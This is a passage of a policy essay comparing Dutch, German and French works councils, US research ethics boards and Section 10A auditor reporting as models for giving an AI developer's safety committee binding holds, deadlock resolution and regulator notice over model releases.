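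If the law allowed it to sue, the regulator could stop a launch during the hold much more easily, because it would not have to prove danger.

Pressure to release the model would be heaviest on 22 June, when the rival would have been selling its model for two weeks and the members would have to vote again to keep their own company's model off the market. An FDA-style hold would continue unless they lifted it, and not acting is easier for a part-time director who has to face the chief executive at the next board meeting. Lawmakers could reduce this drawback of limiting the committee's power by letting one member's vote extend the hold if outside testers had broken the safeguard again.

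## Works councils: resolving deadlock and suspending a decision

Unlike the FDA and the merger authorities, a works council is inside the company whose decisions it can delay. Employees elect it to represent them, and in much of Europe the law gives it rights over management's decisions that the company cannot withdraw. Councils have no say over whether an AI developer may release a model, so they too are only an analogy. But they show how an internal body can lawfully hold up its own management, and what can happen when neither side gives in.

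### A month's pause in the Netherlands

The Dutch *Works Councils Act*, in an English translation by the Social and Economic Council (SER, 2024), requires enterprises with at least 50 staff to have a works council. Management must ask the council in writing for advice before taking certain major decisions, including closures, large investments and the introduction of important technology, and early enough for the advice to make a real difference.

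If management departs from the advice, it must give its reasons and then wait a month before acting, unless the council waives the wait. The wait starts automatically, without a council vote or a court order. During that month, the council can appeal to the Enterprise Chamber, a specialised division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal.

The only ground for an appeal is that management, having weighed the interests involved, "could not in all fairness have arrived at the said decision". Judges apply this test lightly but examine procedure closely. *Enterprise Chamber case law on the right of prior advice* (2025), by the Dutch law firm Houthoff, explains that the chamber first checks whether management consulted the works council in time, supplied full information and gave proper reasons, and only then considers whether the decision was reasonable.

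The one appeal that succeeded in 2024 concerned a decision by the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences to phase out research on monkeys, against its works council's advice. The chamber found that the academy had not shown that it had explored alternatives or justified its timetable, and told it to take a new decision with proper reasons. The academy could presumably have reached the same conclusion again if it had justified it properly.

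The chamber can order management to withdraw a decision, reverse some of its consequences or stop carrying it out, but it cannot infringe rights that third parties have acquired. After an AI launch, a court with these powers could order a developer to take a model offline, but it might have to respect contracts that customers had already signed.

Councils seldom sue, and they now rarely win when a case reaches judgment. Van Slooten's *Is de OR de laatste jaren slechter af bij de OK?* (2022) reports that they filed an average of 65 appeals a year between 1980 and 2018, though the Netherlands has roughly 17,000 councils. They withdrew 73% of those appeals and won 43% of the cases the chamber decided. From 2019 to 2021 they won one case a year, out of six to eight rulings, and in 2024 they won one out of six. One possible cause is a 2018 judgment in which the Dutch Supreme Court stressed how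 much freedom managers have.

These figures understate the councils' influence. Van Slooten counts a withdrawal as a gain for the council, and on that basis councils gained from 87% of appeals up to 2018 and from 70% to 83% in the three later years. This count is generous, since some councils presumably withdraw because they expect to lose. But Houthoff also describes appeals as a bargaining tactic, and councils withdrew 11 of the 18 appeals they filed in 2024. Councils and employers seem to use the month mainly to negotiate under the threat of a lawsuit.

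In 2024 the chamber took 150 days on average to decide works council cases, about five times as long as the one-month pause. A council that wants to keep a decision suspended after the month has to obtain a provisional order, which the chamber can make much sooner. A safety committee with the same rights would be in the same weak position once the month ended.

Dutch management needs the council's consent on a shorter list of subjects, such as working hours and systems for monitoring staff. If the council refuses, management has to ask a local judge for permission. If management acts without consent or permission, the council can invalidate the decision by objecting in writing within a month, and a judge can order management to stop.

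This puts the burden of going to court on management, which a safety committee would want. But the judge can also give permission if important organisational, economic or social reasons require the decision. A developer losing customers to a rival could cite an economic reason at almost every launch, so a law on AI releases should leave that exception out.

### A neutral chair in Germany

German employees can elect a works council in a company with at least five adult staff, but the law does not require them to, according to the Business Location Center's *German Works Council Constitution Act*. Once a council exists, management needs its agreement on matters including working hours, accident prevention and devices designed to monitor employees. Since 1994 the Federal Labour Court has allowed councils to obtain orders against employers who act on these matters without that agreement.

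If the two sides cannot agree, either can take the dispute to a conciliation board, whose decision replaces the missing agreement. An English translation of the Works Constitution Act from the Federal Ministry of Justice sets out the procedure:

1. Management and the council appoint equal numbers of members and choose an independent chair together. If they cannot agree on the chair or the numbers, the labour court decides.
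2. The board holds a hearing, and the members vote without the chair.
3. If the vote is tied, they resume the discussion and vote again, this time with the chair.
4. The chair signs the written decision and sends it to both sides.

Members often vote with the side that appointed them, so the chair's vote is likely to be decisive. Both sides know this from the start, which gives each a reason to propose something the chair could accept.

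Neither side can block the board by staying away. If one side appoints no members, or its members do not turn up, the chair and the members present decide without them. The employer pays for the whole procedure.

Either side then has two weeks to ask the labour court to find that the board exceeded its powers. The judges do not consider whether they would have struck the same balance. The Act also leaves other legal claims open.

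If a works council has to assess the introduction or use of AI, the Act presumes that it needs an outside expert, so management can't argue that the members should do without one. A safety committee of part-time directors would benefit from the same presumption.

### French judges and AI tools

French councils have a weaker right on paper. A company with at least 50 employees must consult its council before introducing new technology, but it can ignore the council's opinion. Consultation may delay a project by one month, or two if the council brings in an expert, according to a note on the legal news site Mondaq. If the council gives no opinion by the deadline, the law treats its silence as a negative opinion and the company can go ahead.

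The right to be consulted is advisory, but it works as a short hold because management may not start a measure until the consultation is over. The Cour de cassation (2024), France's highest court for civil and labour cases, confirmed that a judge can suspend a measure until the employer has held a consultation it skipped.

The court in Nanterre, near Paris, applied this to AI on 14 February 2025. A company had told its council in January 2024 of plans to introduce several AI applications, but refused to consult it. The council sued in June, and management opened a consultation in September. In November the council sued again because staff were already using the tools, according to the law firm CMS's account of the case, *Quand le CSE stoppe le déploiement de l’IA*.

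The company answered that it was only running an experiment. The judge disagreed and treated the pilot as a first stage of deployment, because all the employees concerned were using the tools, at least in part, during what the company called a pilot phase. The judge suspended the tools until the consultation ended, set a penalty of €1,000 for each day the company broke the order, and awarded the council €5,000 in provisional damages, according to the labour law journal Semaine sociale Lamy (2025).

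The council won, but the order came 13 months after the company announced the project and almost three months after the second lawsuit. A committee trying to stop a model launch would need an order within days.

On 10 February 2026, a Paris judge took the opposite view of another pilot, in which volunteers were trying out Microsoft's Copilot assistant for four months and management had not yet decided whether to adopt it. The judge held that no consultation was necessary, partly because the trial was temporary and partly because the council had shown only hypothetical effects on health and little effect on working conditions (CMS, *Copilot 365 n’est pas un projet important*). The two rulings are compatible, because a trial has to wait for consultation only if it begins to carry out a decision rather than inform one. Management can claim that it has not made up its mind, so a judge has to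 look at how many people are using the tool and for what.

Courts have also had to decide when a replacement or an upgrade counts as new technology. In September 2025, another Paris judge ruled on two tools at the broadcaster France Télévisions. The judge suspended a platform that gave staff access to generative AI, because management had never consulted the council about it, although about 800 employees had used it since 2024. The second tool was a chatbot for personnel questions, which the company had rebuilt around a large language model. The *Ordonnance de référé* (Tribunal judiciaire de Paris, 2025) left the new chatbot in service because the council had already given an opinion on the first version and the judge found no new functions likely to affect employees.

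That result may be sensible for a personnel chatbot, but the same reasoning would let an AI developer put a far more capable model behind a familiar product without review.

The Nanterre court was stricter in January 2026. CS Group, a software company, was replacing a program that its staff used to record their skills and produce CVs with two new tools. The old program already used AI, and the judge accepted that the new tools did not do substantially more. But the company planned to extend them from two business units to all employees and to use the data in annual appraisals. The judge suspended both tools because of these effects on staff.

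CS Group had paused the deployment before the ruling, even though its licence for the old program expired in November 2025. This is modest evidence that a lawsuit can delay a project even when a deadline is near. An AI developer would lose far more by missing a launch while a rival gained customers.

The penalties would not deter a large developer either, although a council can go back to court for more. Tribunal judiciaire de Nanterre's *Ordonnance de référé* (2026) set €500 a day for defying the suspension, starting a month after the order was formally served and lasting at most 90 days, or €45,000 in total. The France Télévisions order set €1,500 a day for up to six months, or about €270,000.

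French judges have mostly sided with councils since then. On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal suspended a specialist media company's AI tools, including an in-house editorial assistant, until consultation was complete. The company could not rely on the fact that some employees had already been using AI on their own initiative, according to Flichy Grangé's *Consultation with the Workers' Council before introducing AI technologies into the company* (2026).

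Some lawyers think the courts have gone too far. Grégoire Loiseau, a law professor, argues in CMS's *Intelligence artificielle* that the judge in the France Télévisions case ordered consultation on a mere suspicion of risk. He also argues that a late suspension makes sense only if the council's opinion can still change the project. Management can switch off an AI tool that staff use, so an opinion may still be useful months later, but it would come too late after an open-weight release.

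### Ways to end a deadlock over a model

Under French law, management can proceed once it has consulted the works council, even if the council disagrees. A safety committee that can actually stop a release needs another way to resolve deadlock, and there are five obvious options.

| What ends the deadlock | Speed | Expertise | Resistance to release-date pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full board votes | A day or two | Knows the business, but seldom the test results | Weak |
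| A neutral expert decides | A week or two, if already appointed | Strong on technical evidence | Good, if neither side can dismiss the expert |
| A court decides | Days for an interim order, months for a full ruling | Strong on procedure, weak on model risk | Strong |
| A regulator decides | Depends on its staff and deadline | Potentially strong | Good against the company, less so against politicians |
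| The hold lapses | Fixed in advance | None | None, if the release may then go ahead |

A board vote is quick because the directors already know the company and can meet at short notice. But they also approved the budget that depends on the launch. At OpenAI, where the two boards overlap, a vote of the full board would largely return the question to the people the committee is supposed to check.

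Judges are much harder to pressure. The Dutch cases suggest that, in a dispute about a model, they would check whether the committee received the risk report and whether management answered its objections, then give management the benefit of the doubt on the risk itself. Courts are therefore well suited to enforcing a hold but not to deciding whether a safeguard works.

A regulator could judge the safeguard if it had enough staff, but by Sexton's account CAISI did not. It might also hesitate to delay a national champion's release while the government was worried about foreign competitors. Letting the hold lapse avoids all these problems by leaving the question undecided, so it is best used only when another method fails to produce an answer.

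That leaves the neutral expert, who seems the best choice when the two sides disagree about technical evidence. Such experts are hard to find because few people understand frontier models well enough, and many of those who do have worked for a developer, hold shares in one or hope for a contract. The law would have to require the expert to disclose these interests and prevent the company from hiring the expert for some years afterwards.

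### The June launch before a conciliation board

The company that planned to launch on 1 June has missed that date because testers got past its safeguard against biological weapons. On 6 July management sends the committee a second repair. Outside testers get past this one too, but it takes a specialist five days. The committee rejects the repair on 13 July. Management replies that hardly anyone has that specialist's skills.

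Under a German-style law, management takes the dispute to a conciliation board the next day. The company and the committee chose the board's chair, a retired biosecurity official with a fixed term, in January, before any dispute arose. Management appoints its head of safeguards and an outside security engineer to the board, and the committee appoints a biologist and one of the testers. The release stays barred while the board deliberates.

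The board meets on 20 July. The four members hear the testers and split two to two. When discussion resumes, management offers to block detailed biology questions for everyone except customers it has vetted. The chair wants the testers to attack that restriction first. They try for three days and fail to get through. On 24 July the board votes again, the chair supports a release on those terms, and the proposal passes by three votes to two.

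The company could launch on 25 July, nine days earlier than if the full board had overridden the committee and given a regulator ten days' notice. But the committee has until 7 August to ask a court whether the conciliation board exceeded its powers. If the launch has to wait until that deadline passes, it moves to 8 August, which is later than an override would have allowed. If the launch can go ahead before then, the court may rule after the model is on sale. A reasonable compromise would let an online service start at once, since the company can withdraw it, and make an open-weight release wait.

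If the two sides had not chosen a chair in advance, the committee could reject every candidate while the release stayed barred, and management would have to ask a court to appoint someone. A standing chair prevents this tactic, but management then knows months ahead whose vote it will need. The chair therefore needs protection from dismissal and a fee that does not depend on the result.

The German standard for decisions would also need to change. A conciliation board must give due regard to the interests of both the business and its employees. This suits a dispute over shift times, where a compromise can leave both sides reasonably satisfied, but in a dispute over a model release, a compromise that adopts only part of a safeguard may give no protection. The law should require the board to decide first whether the evidence shows that the remaining risk is acceptable, and to attach conditions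 only if they reduce that risk.

### What a safety committee lacks

Works councils exist to protect employees. The judge in the CS Group case suspended the software because it affected appraisals and working conditions, not because of any danger to the public. If a council at an AI developer brought a claim in France that a new model might help an outsider build a weapon, it would probably fail unless the council could also show an effect on staff.

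Employees also elect council members, who can lose their seats if they give in too easily and who have to face colleagues whose jobs depend on the company if they obstruct every project. No one elects a safety committee to represent the people a model might harm. The board, or whoever appoints the directors, usually chooses its members, so they have less independent support when they refuse a launch. A council can also bargain, for example by accepting new software in return for limits on how managers use the data, but a safety committee should not accept a known danger in return for a concession elsewhere.

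A statute cannot easily give a safety committee an electorate, but it could copy the practical protections that works councils have. German law forbids anyone to obstruct council members or put them at a disadvantage because of their role. Dutch council members meet on paid time and can consult any employee when their council work reasonably requires it. The Dutch Act also makes the council's chair its legal representative and gives the council an express right of appeal. A committee of directors would need a similar clause to be sure that a court would hear its case.

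## Research ethics boards: a binding veto written into law

An American research ethics board, formally called an institutional review board (IRB), can refuse to approve a study, and nobody at the institution can then lawfully go ahead with it. A works council, by contrast, can only delay management until a judge or neutral chair settles the dispute or a time limit runs out. An IRB reviews research on people before it starts, and it often belongs to the university or hospital that wants to do the work. Congress first required such boards in 1974, after the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. This history comes from *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The boards have no role in AI releases, but they are probably the closest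 analogy to a safety committee with a binding veto.

### A rule of two sentences

The Code of Federal Regulations (45 CFR 46.112, *Review by Institution*) lets an institution's officials reject research that its institutional review board (IRB) has approved, but they "may not approve the research if it has not been approved by an IRB". The FDA has a nearly identically worded rule for trials of drugs and medical devices.

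The rules set no deadline after which a researcher may assume approval, so a board's silence has the same effect as refusal. A drug trial that has cleared the FDA's 30-day wait still cannot start until the board votes to approve it.

The FDA's version of the rules, *Institutional Review Boards* in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a board to have at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. Members must stay out of reviews in which they have a conflicting interest. If the board rejects a study, it must give written reasons and let the researcher respond. But the institution designates the board, and the FDA's membership rules do not protect members from removal. Management cannot override the board's veto, but the FDA can set it aside by waiving the review requirement at a sponsor's request.

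Once a study is under way, the board can still suspend or end it if it breaks the board's conditions or if people in it have suffered unexpected serious harm. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Suspension or termination of IRB approval of research*, the board must give its reasons and promptly report the suspension to the researcher, the institution's officials and the head of the federal agency concerned. FDA's *Mandatory IRB Reporting* lists other events that must be reported to FDA, including unanticipated risks to people and serious or continuing breaches of the rules. If a safety committee had to report its own halts like this, the regulator would know about an objection before management could ignore it.

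### Why institutions obey

Federal agencies can impose fines or withhold money, but a board cannot. An institution that wants federal support for research on people must promise in writing to follow the rules (an "assurance") and certify that a board has approved each study. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects*, a study may not start before the agency receives that certification, and the agency can restrict the assurance.

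A drug company that takes no federal money has a different reason to comply. When it applies to sell the drug, the FDA may refuse to consider data from a trial that no board approved, which could waste years of work. The company may still have to submit the data under other rules, so it can't use the missing approval to withhold unfavorable results.

Regulators can also stop research beyond the study in dispute, because an institution that loses its assurance must stop all its federally supported research on people. In May 1999 regulators halted human research at Duke University Medical Center, and within a year they had stopped some or all clinical research at seven other centres, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Preserving Public Trust* (2001).

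The board does not have to sue for any of this to happen. If officials started a study without approval, the regulator could act because a required document was missing, without having to prove that the study was dangerous. (Some research subjects have sued board members themselves, but that is a question of personal liability.)

The veto does not cover all research. For example, a surgeon who tests a new operation with private money and no FDA-regulated products may not need a board's approval under federal law.

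### Two shutdowns

On 2 June 2001 Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old, died after inhaling an unapproved drug in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University (Bren 2001). The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), which oversees research supported by the Department of Health and Human Services, inspected the university from 16 to 18 July. The university's ethics boards had never discussed most new studies at a meeting, according to OHRP's *Human Subjects Protections Under Multiple Project Assurance (MPA) M-1011* (2001). The medical school's boards had no minutes for 18 of their last 21 meetings.

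OHRP suspended the university's assurance on 19 July. The order covered 2,400 experiments with 15,000 participants and $300 million of funding, according to PBS's *Research Halt*. The university called it "unwarranted, unnecessary, paralyzing and precipitous", as quoted in News On 6's *JOHNS HOPKINS' studies involving human subjects suspended following healthy volunteer's death*. Within two days the university produced a plan to correct the faults, and OHRP reinstated the assurance on 22 July.

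After three days, OHRP let studies resume only if a board had already reviewed them properly. The rest stayed suspended until a board had met and approved them, so the quick restart does not show that OHRP gave in to the country's largest recipient of federal research money.

A shutdown in New York lasted much longer. Researchers at the New York State Psychiatric Institute were testing a Parkinson's drug as a treatment for depression. They took ten participants off their psychiatric medication, a step that the board had not approved and the consent form did not mention. One participant, who had received a placebo, died by suicide. The board learned of the death on 26 July 2021 and suspended enrolment on 11 August. By late November it had suspended five of the lead researcher's studies, according to OHRP's *Determination Letter* (2023). The institute had left the change in medication out of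 its first report to OHRP, and the agency funding the study noticed the omission.

Audits then found similar breaches by other researchers. The institute paused all its human research in June 2023, and on 23 June OHRP ordered it to stop all human research supported by HHS, except where continuing was in a participant's best interest. The institute halted 417 studies in all, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS suspends research at New York psychiatric hospital*. OHRP lifted the restriction on 10 January 2025, more than 18 months later. By then the institute was moving its studies to outside boards while it rebuilt its own, according to a letter on the HHS website. OHRP closed the case in April 2025, but the institute agreed to send monthly reports until at least December 2026, according to HHS.

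Neither institution had openly overruled its board. The Hopkins boards had approved studies without proper review, and the New York researchers did not follow the plans their board had approved. The New York board was also careless in another study, where it asked for the consent form to mention the withdrawal of medication, then approved the form several times without it. So the two cases are good evidence that regulators will punish an institution when ethics review fails, but only indirect evidence of what would happen if an institution deliberately overrode its board.

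### How boards use the veto

No national rejection rate appears to exist. Boards must report suspensions to the government, but they must report rejections only to the researcher and the institution.

Some of the best evidence comes from *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (Green, Lowery and colleagues, 2006), which describes seeking approval for the same low-risk observational study at 43 Veterans Affairs clinics. One site rejected the study as too risky and another exempted it from review. About three-quarters of the sites sent the application back at least once, but only 12% required a change to the study's substance or procedure, and most corrections concerned the wording of the consent form. The median time to approval was 286 days.

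Boards' responses to one harmless study suggest that they use the threat of refusal mainly to obtain changes, much as Dutch councils use their month's pause, and that many of the changes are trivial. These responses can't establish how often boards refuse dangerous studies.

GAO tested boards with a study that deserved rejection. Kutz (2009) told Congress in *Human Subjects Research* that investigators had invented a company, a researcher and a surgical device, and had sent a plan for human trials to three commercial boards. One board asked for minor edits, then approved the plan unanimously and called the device "probably very safe". It had accepted a false claim of FDA clearance that a search of a public database would have exposed. The other two boards asked such detailed questions that the investigators gave up, and a member of one called the plan the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on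 this board". None of the three questioned the researcher's forged medical licence.

The investigators also invented a board, registered it with HHS through an online form and advertised "Fast Approval!" A real company sent it a plan to add a clinic to a trial involving invasive surgery. HHS had three employees to handle about 600 registrations and assurances a month, and they did not check whether the information in them was true.

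Three boards are too few to estimate an error rate, and GAO chose ones with light paperwork. But a sponsor looking for an easy review could have chosen boards the same way.

### Looking for a more lenient board

A sponsor can often choose its board, so it can withdraw a study from one that asks hard questions and try another. Commercial boards also earn fees from the companies whose research they review, which gives them a reason to be accommodating. GAO found that independent boards, which have no tie to an institution that conducts or sponsors research, reviewed 25% of research on investigational drugs in 2012 and 48% in 2021. Private equity firms have invested in these boards, and mergers have reduced their number. In *Government Watchdog Report Reveals Conflicts of Interest and Flawed Oversight* (2023), Senator Elizabeth Warren's office blamed private equity for worsening conflicts of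 interest.

The government would struggle to notice a lenient board. The United States has about 2,300 boards. The FDA inspected an average of 133 a year between fiscal years 2010 and 2021, and the Office for Human Research Protections aimed for three or four routine inspections a year. At that pace, the two agencies would need about 17 years to visit every board once. They have never measured how well the boards protect people, partly because no validated method exists.

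One reply is that a commercial board depends on its reputation. ProPublica's *Reports Show Weaknesses in Oversight of Clinical Trials* identified the board that approved the fake device as Coast IRB, which announced its closure within weeks of the hearing, according to Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting*. But Coast lost its reputation because of an undercover investigation, and a sponsor that wanted an easy review would have had no reason to expose the board.

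Another reply is that sponsors rarely look for a second board after a refusal. In 2002 the FDA considered requiring sponsors to disclose earlier reviews of the same study, but it dropped the idea in 2006 after commenters told it that the practice was uncommon. This is weak reassurance, because without a disclosure rule the second board may never learn about the first board's review.

Since 2020, HHS-supported research conducted at more than one American institution has generally had to use a single ethics board acceptable to the funding agency. This rule gives sponsors less freedom to choose a board, but it also removes the chance that a stricter board at another site will notice a danger.

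If the law recognises only a company's own safety committee, management cannot take a model to a rival one. But management could still replace the members until it got the answer it wanted, so a ban on dismissals during a review matters. If the law instead let developers hire an outside committee, they should have to name it before training ends and disclose every earlier refusal.

### The complaint about delay

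Many researchers have the opposite complaint, that boards delay work that could hardly hurt anyone. Green and colleagues spent about 4,680 hours of staff time over 19 months on approvals for one observational study.

Regulators can be overcautious too. A Michigan programme used a simple checklist to cut deadly catheter infections in intensive care. In 2007 OHRP found that the programme should have had fuller ethics review, and data collection stopped. OHRP reversed its position in February 2008 after public criticism.

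Board members have more to fear from approving a dangerous study than from delaying a useful one. A death in a study can halt research across an institution, as it did at Johns Hopkins, but nobody is likely to blame a board for patients who died waiting for a treatment that came a year late. The shutdowns that make the veto credible probably also make boards more cautious about harmless work.

The federal agencies responded in 2017 by exempting more kinds of research and ending regular re-review of some low-risk studies. An older rule also lets one experienced member approve certain low-risk studies alone, though only the full board can reject them. A law on AI releases could copy this rule for minor updates, letting one member clear a change without waiting for a meeting.

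### Applying the veto to a model release

The two-sentence rule would need little rewriting to cover model releases. Executives could decline to release a model the committee had approved, but they could not release one without its approval. As with OpenAI's approval right, a late risk report would only delay the launch, but slow or stubborn members could keep a model off the market indefinitely.

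The New York case, in which researchers ran a different study from the one on paper, also suggests that a committee should check that the company releases the version its members approved.

Ethics boards protect a known group of volunteers, who can read about the risks and withdraw, whereas the people a released model might harm have not agreed to take part. This difference strengthens the case for a veto, but it also makes the risk much harder for a committee to estimate.

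The usual means of enforcement, withholding federal grants or drug approval, would not work on AI developers. They do not need a federal grant to train or sell a model, and current American law does not require them to get approval before selling one.

Lawmakers would have to give the developer something to lose. The nearest equivalent to a research grant is a government contract, so federal agencies could refuse to buy from a developer that had released a model without its committee's approval. That would deter only companies with large public-sector sales. For other companies, the law would need to provide a penalty larger than the profit from launching early, or a regulator with the power to block the release.

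Copying OHRP's power to stop everything at once would be risky, because regulators seldom use such a drastic sanction, and using it takes a great deal of work. The former head of OHRP's compliance division said the New York case took 60–70% of the division's time, according to an article reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society. An order against a single model would be easier for a regulator to seek and for a judge to grant.

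## Auditors and the SEC: notice to a regulator when management does not act

An ethics board that suspends a study has to report the suspension to the government. No comparable rule seems to exist for an AI developer that overrides its safety committee. OpenAI's agreement with California requires notice of changes to its committee's authority but not of an override, and SB 53 requires developers to report safety incidents but not objections. American securities law has dealt with a similar problem since the 1990s. If an outside auditor finds that a company has probably broken the law and management will not correct it, the company must inform the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the markets, and if the company does not, the auditor must. This is close to a rule requiring notice of overrides, though only an analogy because it concerns company accounts.

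### Two deadlines of one business day

Congress added Section 10A to the Securities Exchange Act in December 1995. The U.S. Code sets out a chain of steps:

1. The auditor comes across information suggesting an illegal act, and works out whether one is likely to have occurred and how it could affect the accounts. Breaking any law or regulation counts.
2. Unless the matter is clearly inconsequential, the auditor tells management as soon as practicable and makes sure that the audit committee, the group of directors who oversee the accounts, knows about it.
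3. The auditor reports to the full board if it concludes that the act has a material effect on the accounts, that management has not taken timely and appropriate action, and that this failure is likely to justify resigning or departing from the standard audit report.
4. The board has one business day to notify the SEC, and must send the auditor a copy of the notice.
5. If no copy arrives in time, the auditor has one more business day to send its own report to the SEC. It may resign instead of continuing the audit, but it still has to send the report.

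If the auditor reports to the board on a Monday, the SEC should therefore know by Wednesday.

Nobody can sue the auditor privately over a finding or statement in the report it sends to the SEC. That removes one reason for the auditor to stay silent, but the client can still replace it the next year. The SEC can fine an auditor that wilfully fails to send the report, and anyone else who caused the failure.

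### About five notices a year

The SEC had received only six notices by mid-December 1999, according to GAO's *Securities Exchange Act* (2000). GAO's 2003 follow-up, also titled *Securities Exchange Act*, put the total at 29 by mid-May 2003. The latest count, from the SEC's *Supporting Statement for the Paperwork Reduction Act Information Collection Submission* in early 2025, is an average of about five a year over 29 years, or roughly 145 in all.

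SEC staff told GAO that they investigated every one of the early notices. Of the 29 companies named by May 2003, the SEC had brought actions against 8 and was still investigating 10. It closed the other 11 cases without formal action, some because the company had corrected the problem and others because it had gone out of business or had very few assets.

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants said the numbers were low because management or the board usually takes action once an auditor raises a likely illegal act. If so, the threat of a report to the SEC usually makes reporting unnecessary. The SEC partly agrees, saying the rule gives auditors "additional leverage" over management. But SEC staff also told GAO that some auditors might be deciding that no report was required, an explanation the Institute rejected.

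By the end of 1999 the SEC had found seven more cases in which an auditor or company might have been required to notify it. GAO reported that the SEC cleared four and was pursuing the other three. The sample is tiny, but three possible omissions against six notices make it hard to believe that auditors always reported when they should have.

The totals alone cannot show which explanation is right, because the SEC receives no notice when an auditor persuades management to act or when an auditor ignores the problem. It would help to know how often auditors warn management about a likely illegal act and how many of those warnings lead to a remedy, but nobody appears to collect those figures.

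### KPMG's silence over Xerox

By May 2003 the SEC had filed seven actions against auditors for failing to report under Section 10A. The largest audit it challenged in this period was probably KPMG's audit of Xerox, the copier company. From 1997 to 2000 Xerox used improper accounting to inflate its pre-tax earnings by about $1.5 billion. KPMG offices in Europe, Brazil, Canada and Japan warned the partners in charge that the figures lacked support, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2005). KPMG raised some concerns with Xerox's management, but did not tell the board or the audit committee about the likely illegal acts before the SEC began investigating.

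One KPMG partner questioned several of the adjustments. Xerox complained to KPMG's chairman in 1999, and KPMG replaced the partner after that year's audit, less than two years into an assignment that could have lasted five. The SEC also alleged that an audit partner told a senior colleague KPMG had a "professional obligation" to inform the audit committee, but that the colleague did not do so.

KPMG settled without admitting or denying the findings in the SEC's order and paid $22.475 million, including a $10 million penalty (SEC, 2005). Xerox had paid KPMG $81.8 million over the four years, more than two-thirds of it for work other than auditing. The settlement was little more than a quarter of that total and came about four years after the last audit.

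### BDO's demand for an investigation

The accounting firm BDO came under more obvious deadline pressure in December 2009. Its client, the staffing company General Employment Enterprises, could not account for $2.3 million, about half its assets. Management claimed it had put the money in a certificate of deposit, but the bank had no record of one. Then $2.3 million arrived from three other companies, one of which supposedly belonged to the client's chairman.

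BDO's client wanted to file its annual report by 31 December, but on 22 December BDO sent the client's audit committee a five-page letter demanding an independent investigation before it would finish the audit. The client's chief executive resigned on 23 December, and the next day his successor asked BDO to drop the demand. The SEC's *In the Matter of Sean C. Henaghan, CPA* (2015) quotes the emails that followed. BDO's national director of accounting wrote that there was "something funny going on here", while a partner who handled the new chief executive's other business wanted "to try to salvage an account". On 28 December the partners agreed to withdraw the demand in return for some disclosures about weak financial controls and a promise to keep one of the people involved out of management. BDO then approved the accounts.

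The partners had also avoided naming the problem. While they drafted the letter, the director of accounting described their position as "short of saying we think there is fraud". A week after they dropped the demand, another partner asked whether the client had responded adequately to "a potential illegal act", and noted that the letter had not used those words. In March 2010 prosecutors alleged that the certificate had never existed, and the bank's president later pleaded guilty.

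The SEC found that BDO had violated Section 10A by not determining whether an illegal act had likely occurred. The five partners settled without admitting or denying the findings, and four of them accepted suspensions, according to the SEC. BDO agreed to pay $2.1 million (Accounting Today, *BDO to Pay $2.1 Million to Settle SEC Charges*). The settlement came more than five years after the accounts were published.

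Both firms failed before the one-day deadlines could begin. The deadlines are easy to check, but they start only after the auditor formally concludes that something illegal probably happened and that management has not dealt with it. An auditor who wants to keep a client has an incentive to postpone that conclusion or accept a partial remedy.

### What company lawyers have to report

Company lawyers have a weaker duty, which is to report violations within the company. Congress told the SEC to write rules for them in Section 307 of the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002. Under these rules, a lawyer who learns of evidence of a material violation must tell the company's chief legal officer or chief executive. If neither responds appropriately within a reasonable time, the lawyer must go to the audit committee, another committee of independent directors or the full board. A company can also set up a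 special compliance committee to receive such reports.

The SEC originally wanted the duty to extend outside the company. In November 2002 it proposed a "noisy withdrawal", in which a lawyer who got no proper response would resign and notify the SEC (Simon 2003, *Proposed SEC Standards*; Jones Day, *SEC Adopts Rule on Standards of Professional Conduct for Attorneys*). In January 2003 the SEC adopted the internal duty and postponed a decision on noisy withdrawal. It then proposed an alternative in which the company would report the lawyer's resignation.

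The American Bar Association opposed both versions. According to *Sarbanes-Oxley 307* (Moser and Keller, 2004), it argued that the internal rules should work, so the harm done by compulsory resignation and outside reporting would be unnecessary. Public Citizen, a consumer group, thought the proposal was necessary and compatible with lawyers' duty of confidentiality. The SEC does not appear to have adopted either version. Its final rule allows lawyers to disclose some violations to the SEC but does not require them to.

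By June 2022, almost 19 years after the rule took effect, the SEC had never brought a case alleging that a lawyer failed to report upwards, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *“Minimum Standards” for Lawyers Practicing Before the SEC* (2022). This is probably because the SEC seldom learns about a warning that stays inside a company, especially when legal privilege protects it, though it is possible that every lawyer complied. A regulator would likewise seldom learn about warnings from a safety committee that could complain only to the full board.

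### A statutory veto for audit committees

The Sarbanes–Oxley Act also added to Section 10A a veto held by a committee of directors, which makes it relevant to safety committees. An auditor needs the audit committee's advance approval to sell its audit client most other services, such as tax advice. The law bans some services altogether and waives advance approval for small ones that the company overlooked, if the committee approves them before the audit ends. The committee may delegate approvals to one independent member, who then reports them to the other members.

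The veto covers only what a company buys from its auditor, so it is far narrower than a veto over a product. But the board committee's power comes from federal law rather than a board resolution. The law also protects the committee by barring its members from taking consulting fees from the company and by letting it hire its own lawyers and advisers and decide how much funding they need. The committee must set up a way for employees to raise accounting concerns anonymously. Stock exchanges must refuse to list a company that lacks such a committee, but this penalty does not affect a company whose shares are not listed.

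A law on safety committees could copy most of this. The right to hire advisers at the company's expense would especially help OpenAI's committee, which has no known staff of its own.

### Designing an override notice

A law on model releases could keep Section 10A's reporting chain and short deadlines, but would need a different trigger and a waiting period.

| Element | Section 10A | Override notice for a model |
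|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Auditor concludes that management has not remedied a material illegal act | Company decides to release a model without the committee's written approval |
| Sender | The board; if it fails, the auditor | The company; if it fails, the committee's chair |
| Deadline | One business day for each sender | One business day for each sender; no release until ten days after the regulator receives the notice |
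| Contents | Names, date, and a copy or summary of the auditor's report | Model version, type of release, planned date, risk report, the committee's objection and management's reply |
| Confidentiality | Not public | Details that would help an attacker stay secret; the rest becomes public before release |
| Protection | No private lawsuits over the auditor's report to the SEC | The same immunity, and a ban on removing members or punishing staff |

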